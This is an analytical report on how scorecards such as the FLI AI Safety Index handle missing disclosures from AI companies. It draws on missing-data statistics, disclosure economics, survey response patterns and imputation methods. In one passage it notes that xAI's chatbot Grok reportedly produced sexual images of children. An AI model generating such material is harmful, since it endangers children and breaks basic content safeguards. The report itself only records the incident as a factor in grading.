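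Analysts can recover the distribution from some MNAR data. One example is the block-parallel model, which Mohan and colleagues introduced and *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) discusses. In this model, a variable may affect whether other variables are missing but not whether it is missing itself. Suppose companies with a serious safety incident are less likely to publish their test results, and companies with bad test results are less likely to report incidents. Whether one value is missing then depends on another value that may also be missing, so the data are MNAR.

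The analyst can still work backwards from the companies that publish both test results and incident reports. Suppose 8 companies report good test results and a serious incident. Of all companies that report a serious incident, 40% publish their test results, and of all companies that publish good test results, 50% report whether they have had an incident. The 8 visible companies then represent 8 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 40 companies with good results and a serious incident. Repeating this for every combination of test result and incident record gives the whole distribution.

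This method needs far more than nine companies to give stable percentages. It also assumes that a company's test results don't directly affect whether it publishes them, and a sceptical reader of a system card would doubt that assumption.

### What the data can and cannot settle

An assessor generally cannot tell from the available scores whether the blanks are missing at random (MAR). In the invented case where companies publish 90% of good results and 30% of bad ones, 36 of the 50 companies with a framework publish good results, 3 publish bad ones and 11 publish nothing. Of those 11 silent companies, 4 have good results and 7 have bad ones. An analyst who assumed that they resembled the other 39 would estimate about 10 good and 1 bad. Both splits are fully consistent with the published results, so the analyst cannot tell from those results which is correct.

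In 2008 the statistician Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proved a general form of this result, showing that every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart that fits the observed data equally well. Morikawa and colleagues add that the counterpart built by Molenberghs's method always reproduces the observed data, but is strictly MAR only if the original model meets their weaker condition. This makes little difference to scorecards, because scores such as letter grades take a limited number of values. In the 1990s Richard Gill, James Robins and others had already shown that a MAR explanation exists for any pattern of observed data on such scores, if the analyst places no other restriction on them. The MAR explanation will usually imply different values for the hidden scores, which the assessor wants to know.

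Anyone who treats blanks as MNAR therefore has to add an assumption from outside the data. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) describes the two usual ways to do so. A selection model specifies how likely companies with good or bad practice are to publish, while a pattern-mixture model specifies how practice differs between companies that publish and those that don't.

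Some narrower claims are testable. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) shows that particular missingness graphs, including some MNAR ones, restrict what the observed data can look like. With two yes-or-no indicators, an outsider can see nine outcomes: four if both values are available, two if only the first is, two if only the second is, and one if neither is. The proportions of these outcomes sum to one, so eight of them are independent. One of the paper's MAR graphs has only seven parameters, so it cannot fit every set of proportions, and a bad fit would count against it. A good fit would not prove the graph right, because other graphs might fit as well.

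Analysts can also check whether blanks are MCAR by comparing companies with and without them. The five companies that answered the 2026 AI Safety Index survey were the five with the highest overall scores. If five of the nine companies had answered at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 126. Answering may explain part of this link, since it earns credit on one indicator and gives reviewers more to reward. Z.ai, which answered, finished barely ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Even so, the blanks in the survey are unlikely to be MCAR. They could be MAR, if well-run companies are more willing to answer regardless of what they would report, or MNAR, if companies answer when they have something good to report.

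An example from another field shows how easily such a test can miss the most important bias. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) collected 2,507 published comparisons between methods of scientific analysis. Only 45% gave computing costs in numbers, and the researchers worried that authors might omit costs that made AI look bad. They therefore tested whether authors gave numerical costs more often when AI performed better, using the 1,122 cases in which AI replaced an older method. They found no evidence of this (p = 0.814). If cost reporting were unrelated to performance, a difference at least as large as theirs would occur about 81% of the time.

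But this test compared cost reporting with performance, not with cost, so authors could still have hidden high costs whether or not the AI performed well. Manso and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not rule out every reporting bias, and their data suggest one. For every case, they recorded whether AI cost more or less than the older method, even if the authors gave no figures. Their published percentages imply that authors gave numerical costs in about 33% of the 729 cases in which AI cost more, and about 50% of the 393 in which it cost the same or less. Differences between fields and methods may explain part of this gap, but selective reporting would produce the same pattern.

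The researchers could make this second comparison because they had a rough measure of cost for every case. Assessors of AI companies rarely have even a rough measure of the practice they cannot see.

### What developers leave out of their reports

Several studies have measured where evidence on AI safety is missing. Stanford HAI listed the benchmark results that developers reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its tables contain 36 of 63 possible results for nine general capability benchmarks, but 5 of 63 for nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the safety and responsible AI benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to harmful requests.

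An empty cell does not show that a developer did no safety testing, because many cells are empty for lack of comparable results. Stanford HAI notes that developers run internal evaluations and try to break their own models but seldom report the results on shared benchmarks. Independent testing platforms fill few of the gaps because they concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics.

Reed and colleagues looked more closely at what developers report about tests for chemical and biological risks. They compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of the details outsiders need to judge such a test. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria fully or in part, but coverage of any single test was much thinner. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best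 in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion about risk. All three companies may have left out the same details for a shared reason, such as security, or because nobody had thought to include them. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation when one company published a detail that another left out. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available and excluded companies that had published too little to compare, so the gaps across the industry were probably larger.

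In two of the case studies, the missing details made a model look less capable of causing harm. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When the researchers added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a multiple-choice test of virology skills. The test's makers later used a harder version, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The makers published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so this case is not evidence of concealment, but it shows that an innocent omission can still bias the evidence in one direction.

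Evidence is also scarcer for harder tests. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) gathered public evidence on seven indicators for ten models and had to estimate 13 of the 70 values. Eleven of those estimates were for three models, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5. In a separate classification of their sources, they found direct evidence on resistance to a single attack for seven of the ten models, but on resistance to 100 attempts for only two. Claude Opus 4.5, which had direct evidence on both, scored 0.95 out of 1 against a single attack and 0.37 against 100. An assessor who dropped the 100-attempt test for lack of data would keep the easier test and make the models look safer than they are.

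Ulurmak and Kurban, whose survey covers 373 studies, argue that academics have more reason to publish a successful attack on a model than a failed one. Developers have more reason to describe the defences they tested than the attacks they never tried. Academic papers may therefore make models look less secure than they are, and company reports may make them look more secure.

How a company releases its models also affects what evidence exists. Outsiders can examine and attack an open-weight model in ways they can't with a closed model, which they can reach only through the developer's servers. The developer of a closed model may publish internal evaluations that nobody else could run. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that more known failures in open models may only mean that those models are easier to test, and that fuller documentation of closed models may only mean that their developers have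 more capacity to write reports.

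## Does a company's silence mean that it does little?

An assessor who does not know why an entry is blank can still ask what kind of company would choose to stay silent. Economists have studied the same problem in markets where sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Their best-known argument implies that buyers should assume the worst about a silent seller. Its assumptions only partly fit AI companies, so silence should usually lower an assessor's estimate of a company's safety practice, but seldom to the lowest possible level.

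### Why the best companies should publish first

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument, now known as unravelling, in 1981. Suppose five AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, and their testing deserves an A, a B, a C, a D and an F, worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Each company knows its own grade and can prove it at no cost, but cannot fake a better one. Outsiders know the five grades but not which company has which. Every company wants outsiders to think well of it.

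If nobody publishes, outsiders can only assume that each company is average, at 2.0. The companies with an A and a B would be rated higher if they published, so they do. Outsiders then know that the other three have a C, a D and an F, and lower their estimate for each to 1.0. Now the company with a C gains by publishing, and once it does, so does the company with a D.

| Companies still silent | Outsiders' estimate for each | Who gains by publishing |
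|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, F | 2.0 | A and B |
| C, D, F | 1.0 | C |
| D, F | 0.5 | D |
| F | 0 | Nobody |

The company with an F has no reason to publish, but others can infer its grade from its silence. The process need not take several rounds, because the other companies can foresee the outcome and publish at once. If AI companies behaved this way, an assessor could safely treat every blank as the lowest possible grade.

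### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. In a simplified version of his model, companies' quality varies evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing costs every company the same amount, c. Companies below some threshold t stay silent, so outsiders estimate a silent company's quality at t/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

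t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

The average quality of the silent companies is therefore c. If publishing costs 0.1, the bottom 20% of companies stay silent and average 0.1. If it costs 0.3, the bottom 60% stay silent and average 0.3. If it costs 0.5 or more, no company publishes, so outsiders learn nothing from silence.

Publishing some safety work hurts a company more the better the work is, because better work contains more secrets. Suppose publishing lowers a company's quality score by 60%. Even a perfect company would keep only 0.4 by publishing, and would get 0.5 by staying silent with everyone else, so no company publishes. If the loss were 40% instead, the best of the silent companies would always keep more by publishing (0.6 of its quality) than by staying silent (half of it), and unravelling would continue until every company published.

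### When a company may have nothing to show

Another accounting researcher, Ronald Dye, pointed out in 1985 that outsiders may not know whether a company has any evidence to publish. A company with poor results can then stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish it from companies that have no results.

Suppose again that quality varies evenly from 0 to 1. Each company has evidence that it can show with probability p, whatever its quality, and publishing is free. Companies with evidence publish it if their quality is above a threshold t. The silent companies are a mixture of those without evidence, which average 1/2, and those hiding a quality below t, which average t/2. Their overall average is:

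[(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A company at the threshold gains nothing from publishing, so t must equal this average. Setting them equal and rearranging gives:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is both the threshold and the expected quality of a silent company:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

By the same algebra, a share √(1 − p) of all companies stay silent, and a share 1 − √(1 − p) of the silent ones are withholding something.

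| Chance of having evidence, p | Expected quality if silent | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies that are withholding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Silence always lowers the estimate of a company's quality below the average of 0.5. The drop is slight when few companies would have evidence, and the estimate approaches the bottom of the scale only when nearly all of them would. About 35% of silent companies are better than the average company at p = 0.5, and about 16% are at p = 0.9.

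Dye assumes that evidence and quality are unrelated, which is too favorable to AI companies in one respect. A company that never tested its model has no test results to show, and not testing is itself poor practice. If companies without evidence had an average quality of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the expected quality of a silent company at p = 0.5 would fall from 0.41 to 0.18.

### Which indicators fit the argument

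How much an assessor can infer from silence depends on the indicator. The judgements in this table follow from the two models and are rough.

| Indicator | Is it cheap to publish? | Would good practice produce proof? | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes, the document itself | Almost certainly no finished framework |
| Whistleblowing policy | Yes | Yes, the document itself | No policy, or a weak one |
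| Dangerous capability evaluations | A summary is, but details may help attackers | Yes, if the company ran them | Little testing, or unwelcome results |
| Security of model weights | No, and better security may have more to hide | Yes | Very little |
| Safety culture | Yes | No, because outsiders cannot check the company's description | Very little |

Whistleblowing policies nearly meet the conditions for unravelling, yet companies have been slow to publish them. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only one of seven companies, OpenAI, had published its full policy, and it did so only after the press revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. A year later, the institute found that two of nine companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published their policies.

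Anthropic's case shows that silence can mislead even when publishing takes little effort. The company had no public policy in Summer 2025, but by that autumn it was sharing details of one with the institute and promising to publish it, so it probably already had a policy while it was silent. In 2026 its governance grade, a B, was the highest of the nine.

The unravelling argument also assumes that companies can prove what they disclose, but they tell assessors many things without proof. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) includes several practices that companies reported in its survey but had apparently not published. Zhipu AI reported that it assessed risks before training its models, that an outside company tested for dangerous capabilities, and that it used watermarks, which its website did not seem to document. xAI reported working with two outside companies,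 Surge and Scale, on tests before release. If these reports were true, the companies had done safety work that could not be seen from public evidence.

xAI got no visible credit for reporting it. The reviewers gave the company 0 for risk assessment, and the institute noted that xAI had published no substantive pre-release evaluations. Zhipu AI scored 1.55, slightly more than Meta. A company that expects reviewers to discount its unsupported claims has less reason to make them, even if they are true.

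### Evidence from health insurance and the laboratory

Outsiders rarely find out how good a silent company was. American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that cover care through their own networks of doctors and hospitals, were an exception in the late 1990s. An HMO could let the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit, publish its quality scores one year and withdraw the next, leaving a record of how good it had been. The scores covered measures such as the share of women who had had a mammogram.

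Danny McCormick led a study of the withdrawals, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2002. Of the 329 plans that disclosed their scores in 1997, 161 (49%) stopped in 1998. Of the 292 that disclosed in 1998, 67 (23%) stopped in 1999. After adjusting for the type of plan and how it collected its data, the researchers found that the lowest-scoring third of plans had 3.6 times the odds of withdrawing of the highest-scoring third in 1998, and 5.7 times the odds in 1999. The 1999 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 17.7.

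These are ratios of odds, not of probabilities, so they do not mean that low-scoring plans were 3.6 times as likely to withdraw. If 34% of the top-scoring plans withdrew in 1998, for example, a ratio of 3.6 implies that about 65% of the lowest-scoring plans did, which would be consistent with the overall rate of 49%. About one in three of the silent plans from these two groups would then have been a top scorer. Silence was evidence that a plan had scored poorly, but a reader who assumed this of every silent plan would often have been wrong.

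The NCQA disputed the finding and called its system "effective", The Harvard Crimson reported. It was defending its own ratings, but it could fairly have pointed out that the study used each plan's score from the year before the plan stopped disclosing its scores, so the study could not show how good the plan was afterwards.

Selective withdrawal also distorts averages. David Himmelstein, who co-wrote the study, said that average published scores could improve even if actual quality was falling. His statement was published by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. If three plans score 80, 70 and 60, their average is 70. If the lowest-scoring plan then stops publishing and the other two each drop two points, the published average rises to 73. An average of the test results that AI companies choose to report could rise in the same way.

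Whether a company benefits from silence depends on how readers interpret it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied this in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who had to act on whatever the sender revealed. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld closely followed their beliefs about what receivers would do, and these beliefs were accurate on average. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about silence unless they had repeated feedback.

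Suppose outsiders in the five-company example always treat a silent company as a C. The companies with an A and a B publish, but the other three stay silent because they would gain nothing by publishing. Those three deserve an average of 1.0, half of the 2.0 that outsiders assume. Unravelling stops because outsiders never lower their estimate.

People who read about AI companies seldom learn what a silent company was doing, so they get little of the feedback that helped the receivers. An article on VoxEU, a website for economic research, concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Expert reviewers may instead judge silent companies too harshly. In 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index gave four companies that had offered little or nothing to assess an F for risk assessment, although Dye's model suggests that some silent companies do better than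 that.

### Who answers the Future of Life Institute's survey

The institute behind the AI Safety Index grades companies whether or not they answer its survey, which allows a small test of these ideas. In 2026, all five companies that answered ranked above the four that Axios named as not responding (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral).

The earlier editions show that this pattern is recent. The numbers in brackets are overall ranks, and the averages come from the published overall scores.

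| Edition | Answered | Average score | Did not answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Zhipu AI (4), xAI (5) | 0.93 | Anthropic (1), Google DeepMind (2), OpenAI (3), Meta (6) | 1.41 |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI (2), xAI (4), Zhipu AI (6) | 1.32 | Anthropic (1), Google DeepMind (3), Meta (5), DeepSeek (7) | 1.46 |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic (1), OpenAI (2), Google DeepMind (3), xAI (4), Z.ai (5) | 1.87 | Meta (6), DeepSeek (7), Alibaba Cloud (8) | 1.03 |
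| Summer 2026 | Anthropic (1), OpenAI (2), Google DeepMind (3), Meta (4), Z.ai (5) | 1.83 | Alibaba Cloud (6), xAI (7), DeepSeek (8), Mistral (9) | 0.58 |

For 2024, the table lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as not answering because they only referred the institute to material they had already published. OpenAI declined to support the project.

In the first two editions, the companies that did not answer the survey scored higher on average than those that did, and Anthropic came first both times without answering, so it would have been misleading to take silence as a sign of weak practice. The pattern reversed in Winter 2025, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind began to answer. By then the survey was much less work, as the institute had cut it from 85 questions in 2024 to 34 for Summer 2025.

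If answering raises a company's score, or if companies start answering as their practice improves, scores should rise when companies start answering and fall when they stop. The next table compares the score change of each company that started or stopped answering with the average change among companies in both editions that did neither.

| Company | What changed | Score before | Score after | Change | Average change for the others |
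|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Started in Summer 2025 | 1.32 | 2.10 | +0.78 | +0.22 |
| Anthropic | Started in Winter 2025 | 2.64 | 2.67 | +0.03 | +0.27 |
| Google DeepMind | Started in Winter 2025 | 1.76 | 2.08 | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Meta | Started in Summer 2026 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | −0.17 |
| xAI | Stopped in Summer 2026 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | −0.17 |

Four of the five companies moved in the expected direction relative to the others, but each had other reasons to move. OpenAI's rise coincided with a new list of indicators. Meta had published a fuller safety framework, and the institute's reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle. Anthropic, whose safety work was already well documented, gained almost nothing.

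xAI's fall looks like the clearest penalty for silence. Its grade dropped from a C to a D for information sharing and from a D to an F for governance, the two domains that draw most heavily on the survey. Yet DeepSeek, which answered neither time, also lost about a full point in each of these domains. Z.ai, which answered both times, fell from a D to an F for governance too. Something other than silence must have lowered the governance grades, such as a tougher panel or events during those months. For xAI, the reviewers also cited gaps in its evaluations and reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children.

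Several explanations could account for the link between answering and ranking in the last two editions:

- **Weak practice.** Companies with little to report may prefer not to say so.
- **Credit for answering.** Answering the survey is itself one of the Index's indicators.
- **Extra evidence.** Answers give reviewers something to grade on other indicators.
- **Staff and habits.** A company that already writes long system cards can easily answer 35 questions.
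- **Indifference to the Index.** A company that rejects the institute's priorities, or whose customers never read the Index, has little to gain by answering.

Credit for answering is too small to explain the gap of 1.25 in 2026 between the average scores of companies that answered and companies that did not. With equal weights, even the full difference between an F and an A+ on this indicator would add only 4.3/60 = 0.07 to a company's overall score. That could still have put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud in Summer 2026, and ahead of Meta, which it beat by 0.02, the winter before. Without the credit, then, the companies that answered might not all have outscored those that did not, either time.

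The rule was different in 2024, when a company that did not engage with the survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain. That would have lowered the company's overall score by 0.06 if a step meant a third of a letter grade, or by 0.17 if it meant a full letter. The companies that answered still scored lower on average than those that did not.

The extra evidence probably matters more. In 2026, 16 of the survey questions concerned whistleblowing, which accounts for three of the four governance indicators. Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed parts of their whistleblowing policies in their answers. Companies can also reveal weaknesses in the survey. Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its model, and OpenAI stated that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. These admissions fit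 the unravelling argument, since a company loses little by admitting a weakness that readers would have assumed anyway.

Even the five companies that answered left many questions blank. The institute's published responses include only one answer about deadlines for investigating a whistleblower's report, and two about whether employment agreements could deter staff from speaking up. The reviewers found that published policies were weakest at the investigation stage, where even the leading companies scored at or near zero. Companies may therefore have skipped the questions on which they did worst, although a company with a public policy may have seen no need to repeat it.

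Staff and habits cannot fully explain the silence. Z.ai has answered all four surveys, while Alibaba Cloud, part of a far larger group, has answered neither of the two it received. Indifference to the Index is harder to rule out. Nobody outside these companies knows how much they value their grade, and a company that doesn't want the assessor's approval has no reason to disclose even good practices to win it.

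Several silences from one company may also be weaker evidence than they seem. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not answer the 2026 survey, have published no safety framework, and reported nothing about tests for biological and chemical risks. Suppose companies with weak practice are twice as likely as those with strong practice to stay silent on any one topic. If a company decided separately whether to disclose each of these things, its three silences would multiply the odds that its practice is weak by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If all three came from one company-wide habit of saying little, they would only double the odds.

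## Should a blank be scored zero, left out or estimated?

How to treat a blank depends on what the indicator measures and why the evidence is missing. Zero is appropriate when the indicator measures disclosure, because a blank means the company has not disclosed the information. Leaving the indicator out is appropriate when the practice does not apply to the company. For most other practices, an estimate will usually be closer to the truth, but AI scorecards cover so few companies that the estimates are very uncertain.

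### One gap, three treatments

The Future of Life Institute leaves investment in protecting model weights out of its Index because companies rarely disclose it. Two other assessments included weight security and gave most companies zero for it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three concern weight security: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company scored 1 if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. It scored 0 if the documents were not convincing or if the researchers found none. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside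 analysis.

The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google met one. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, because one of its charts credits Palantir with all three indicators. The text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, which is consistent only with the 17% average.

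Wang and colleagues defend their rule by noting that the commitments were public and high-profile, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Using only companies' own documents also lets each company control its score. But they concede that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, promised publication, so a company could keep the other seven without leaving any evidence. They also accept that full openness about security protections could weaken those protections, but note that at least one company had published enough to meet each security indicator, so the others could probably say more without harm.

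That reply is more convincing about whether a practice exists than about how good it is. A company can safely announce that it has an insider-threat programme, but the announcement does not show that the programme works, and explaining how it catches people is riskier. The 17% therefore measures how much companies had said about security by the end of 2024, and is weak evidence of how well they protected their weights.

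A zero can be a judgement on a plan that the assessor has read. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave "Prep for extreme security" 12% of its overall score. In July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 5% in this category, Anthropic 3%, and the other five companies zero. The scores are low partly because the standard is very demanding. AI Lab Watch assessed whether companies were preparing to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations in the world. In a separate article, it compared companies' published plans with a five-level security scale from RAND, a research institute. It found that the companies were aiming for about level 3 or 4, and argued that very powerful AI would need level 5.

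The same article describes companies' security as opaque and adds that a company cannot simply choose to demonstrate how secure it is, which is another reason to infer little from silence about security. AI Lab Watch allowed for poor evidence in its weights, which reflected each criterion's importance and how much it revealed about a company. It called the weights and scores largely "judgment calls". Without the security category, Anthropic's overall score would have been about 30% instead of 27%.

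The White House study published every company's result on every indicator, so an outsider can recalculate the scores under other rules. The table shows what Meta's overall score would be under five rules for handling blanks if its three zeros for weight security were blanks.

| Rule | Meta's security score, out of 3 | Meta's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Score zero | 0 | 66.7% |
| Copy the most similar company with evidence (Google) | 1 | 70.0% |
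| Predict from the other 27 indicators | 1.44 | 71.5% |
| Use the average of the five companies with evidence | 1.6 | 72.0% |
| Leave security out for every company | None | 74.1% |

Microsoft scored 73.3% in the study, almost seven points more than Meta. If the researchers had left security out, the two companies would have tied at 74.1%, and Google would have tied with Anthropic at 81.5%.

### What each rule assumes

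Scoring a blank as zero assumes that a company without evidence does nothing. A zero is correct by definition when the indicator measures disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's transparency index, for example, IBM scored 95 out of 100 in 2025 for what it had published, and a developer deserves no credit for documentation it keeps secret. Zero is also a fair estimate when good practice would almost certainly leave public proof, as with a safety framework. It is a poor estimate for security. Google has defended valuable data for decades, yet it met fewer of the White House security indicators than Anthropic, a much younger company.

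A zero also does not distinguish a document that fails a test from one that nobody has found. Assessors could record the difference with little extra work by using one code for "evidence of poor practice" and another for "no evidence", even if both count as zero in the total.

Some blanks arise because the indicator does not apply. The White House study has four indicators on marking AI-generated audio and images, and companies that make no such models still received the points. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks on these four. A company that met 7 of the other 26 indicators would score 27% on those alone, but 37% with the four points added. Weight security had the opposite problem, because companies that mostly do not develop models could score zero for failing to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues recognise both problems and recommend tailoring commitments to each company's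 role. An assessor could instead leave out the indicators that do not apply and average the rest.

If the indicator does apply, leaving out the blank assumes that the company does as well on it as on everything else. The JRC warns in its training slides that this may encourage countries not to report bad results. The same holds for companies, since one with nine grades of 2.0 would fall to 1.9 if it published a tenth result worth 1.0, but stay at 2.0 if it didn't. The JRC also suggests keeping an indicator only if at least 65% of the units have data on it, and a unit only if it has data on at least 65% of the indicators. With nine AI companies, an indicator would need data on at least six, but only five answered the survey for the 2026 AI Safety Index.

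An assessor can instead fill a blank with the average of other companies. This assumes that a silent company is typical of those that published, and it makes companies look more alike than they are. The JRC describes a better version used in the Cultural and Creative Cities Monitor, an index of European cities. Its compilers filled some blanks with the average of cities of similar population, income and employment. For the rest, they averaged the three cities with the most similar results on the other indicators. This "hot deck" method, which borrows real values from similar cases, also gave Meta its score in the table. The score came from Google, which differed from Meta on only 2 of the other 27 indicators.

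AI has few similar companies from which to estimate a missing grade. DeepSeek's closest peers in the AI Safety Index are the other two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. All three received an F for risk assessment in 2026, so the peers' average would have correctly estimated DeepSeek's grade. For current harms, the estimate would have been a full grade point too high, because both peers received a C- and DeepSeek received a D-.

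Regression uses more of the available information. The analyst fits an equation to the companies that have a value, predicting it from their other scores, and then applies the equation to the companies without one. This assumes that the same relationship holds for companies that don't disclose a value. The method works best when the indicators are closely related and many companies have values. Because every prediction falls exactly on the fitted line, the filled values vary too little. Stochastic regression adds a random error to each prediction to restore some of the natural variation.

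Expert judgement can take account of facts that no equation includes, such as a leaked memo or a change of management. The Future of Life Institute's panel uses such judgement implicitly, because each reviewer has to decide how an empty cell affects the domain grade, and one may treat it as a zero while another ignores it. The institute recognises that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, but the published average does not show how they treated the blanks. Assessors could make this visible by asking each reviewer for a best guess and a plausible range for the missing practice. AI Lab Watch gave a similar estimate in words when it judged that OpenAI's "High" security standard sounded like level 2 on the RAND scale "or slightly better", although the standard was too vague to say for certain.

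### Testing the rules on known grades

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the JRC, recommends hiding some known values and comparing how well several methods estimate them, as in the earlier test on existential safety.

The 2026 AI Safety Index has 54 domain grades, six for each of nine companies. The table below shows the average size of the error, in grade points, when each grade is hidden in turn and estimated by each of four rules. The last rule takes the company's average in the other five domains and adjusts it for how hard the hidden domain is, using the gap between the other companies' average in that domain and their average in the other five.

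| Rule | All nine companies | Five that answered the survey | Four that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.08 | 1.64 | 0.37 |
| Average of the other companies | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Company's own average (same as leaving out) | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Own average, adjusted for the domain | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Scoring blanks as zero was the least accurate rule overall, but for the four companies that did not answer the survey it was as accurate as the best rule. Filling blanks with the average of the other companies' scores was the least accurate rule for those four. It would have given Mistral a D for risk assessment, where the panel gave an F.

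The result for the silent companies is partly circular. Reviewers gave low grades to companies that offered them little to assess, so zero may predict those grades well because the reviewers had already treated silence as zero. The prediction errors might be quite different if the hidden grades reflected what the companies actually did. The test also hides every grade in turn, whereas real companies choose what to withhold.

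Even the best rule predicted some impossible scores, such as −0.76 for Mistral on existential safety, where the scale starts at 0. An assessor would raise that to an F, which is the correct grade.

### How multiple imputation works

All these rules put one number in the blank, and later calculations treat it as though someone had measured it. Multiple imputation keeps the uncertainty. Donald Rubin, who classified the types of missing data in 1976, developed the method in the following years. An assessor would use it in these steps:

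1. Fit a model that predicts the missing indicator from the others, using the companies with values.
2. Draw a new set of coefficients at random from the range that the data support, because the fitted ones are themselves uncertain.
3. Use these coefficients to predict each blank, and add a random error to each prediction.
4. Calculate every company's composite score from the completed grid.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are m completed grids.
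6. Average the m results, and measure how much they vary.

Rubin's rule for the total variance T of the averaged score is:

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

W is the average variance within the completed grids, which is the uncertainty that would remain if nothing were missing. For a company's grade, this uncertainty could come from disagreement between reviewers. B is the variance between the m results, which comes from the blanks. The extra B/m accounts for using only m draws.

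Suppose five completed grids give a company composite scores of 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.1. The average is 2.1. The squared differences from it add up to 0.10, and dividing by m − 1 gives B = 0.025. If disagreement between reviewers gives each score a standard error of 0.1, then W = 0.1² = 0.01, and:

T = 0.01 + (1 + 1/5) × 0.025 = 0.04

The standard error is the square root of T, or 0.2. An assessor who filled each blank once and treated the estimates as observed scores would report 0.1, half the correct figure. With so few draws, Rubin's method gives a 95% interval of about 1.63 to 2.57, or from a D+ to a C+.

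For the AI Safety Index, only the Future of Life Institute could work out W, since outsiders do not see the individual reviewers' grades.

### Why nine companies are too few

A common version of multiple imputation assumes that the indicators follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. For the 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index, the analyst would have to estimate 37 averages, 37 variances and 666 covariances, which describe how each pair of indicators varies together. That is 740 numbers to estimate from a grid that would hold only 333 scores even if none were blank.

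A simpler model needs fewer numbers but can still be very imprecise. The regression that gave Meta 1.44 points for security used five companies and one predictor, their average on the other 27 White House indicators:

security score = −0.38 + 1.17 × average on the other indicators

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A company that scores 10 percentage points higher on the other indicators should score about 12 points higher on security. But the 95% interval for that difference runs from 39 points lower to 62 points higher, so the data do not show whether companies that do well on the other indicators have better or worse security.

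Such a line can give impossible estimates for a company unlike those used to fit it. Apple met 4 of the other 27 indicators, while each of the five companies with evidence met at least 19. The line predicts a security score of −21% for Apple. The OECD advises index-makers to check whether their imputed values make sense, and gives impossible negative values as an example.

Analysts could reduce these problems with simpler models or by building in prior beliefs about how indicators relate. With only nine companies, though, the results would depend heavily on those beliefs. Adding companies would help only if they resembled the ones that did not disclose and had published the values those companies left out.

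No such model can estimate a dropped indicator, like spending on weight security, from the scorecard alone. The assessor would need outside information, such as confidential data from a few companies or experts' estimates.

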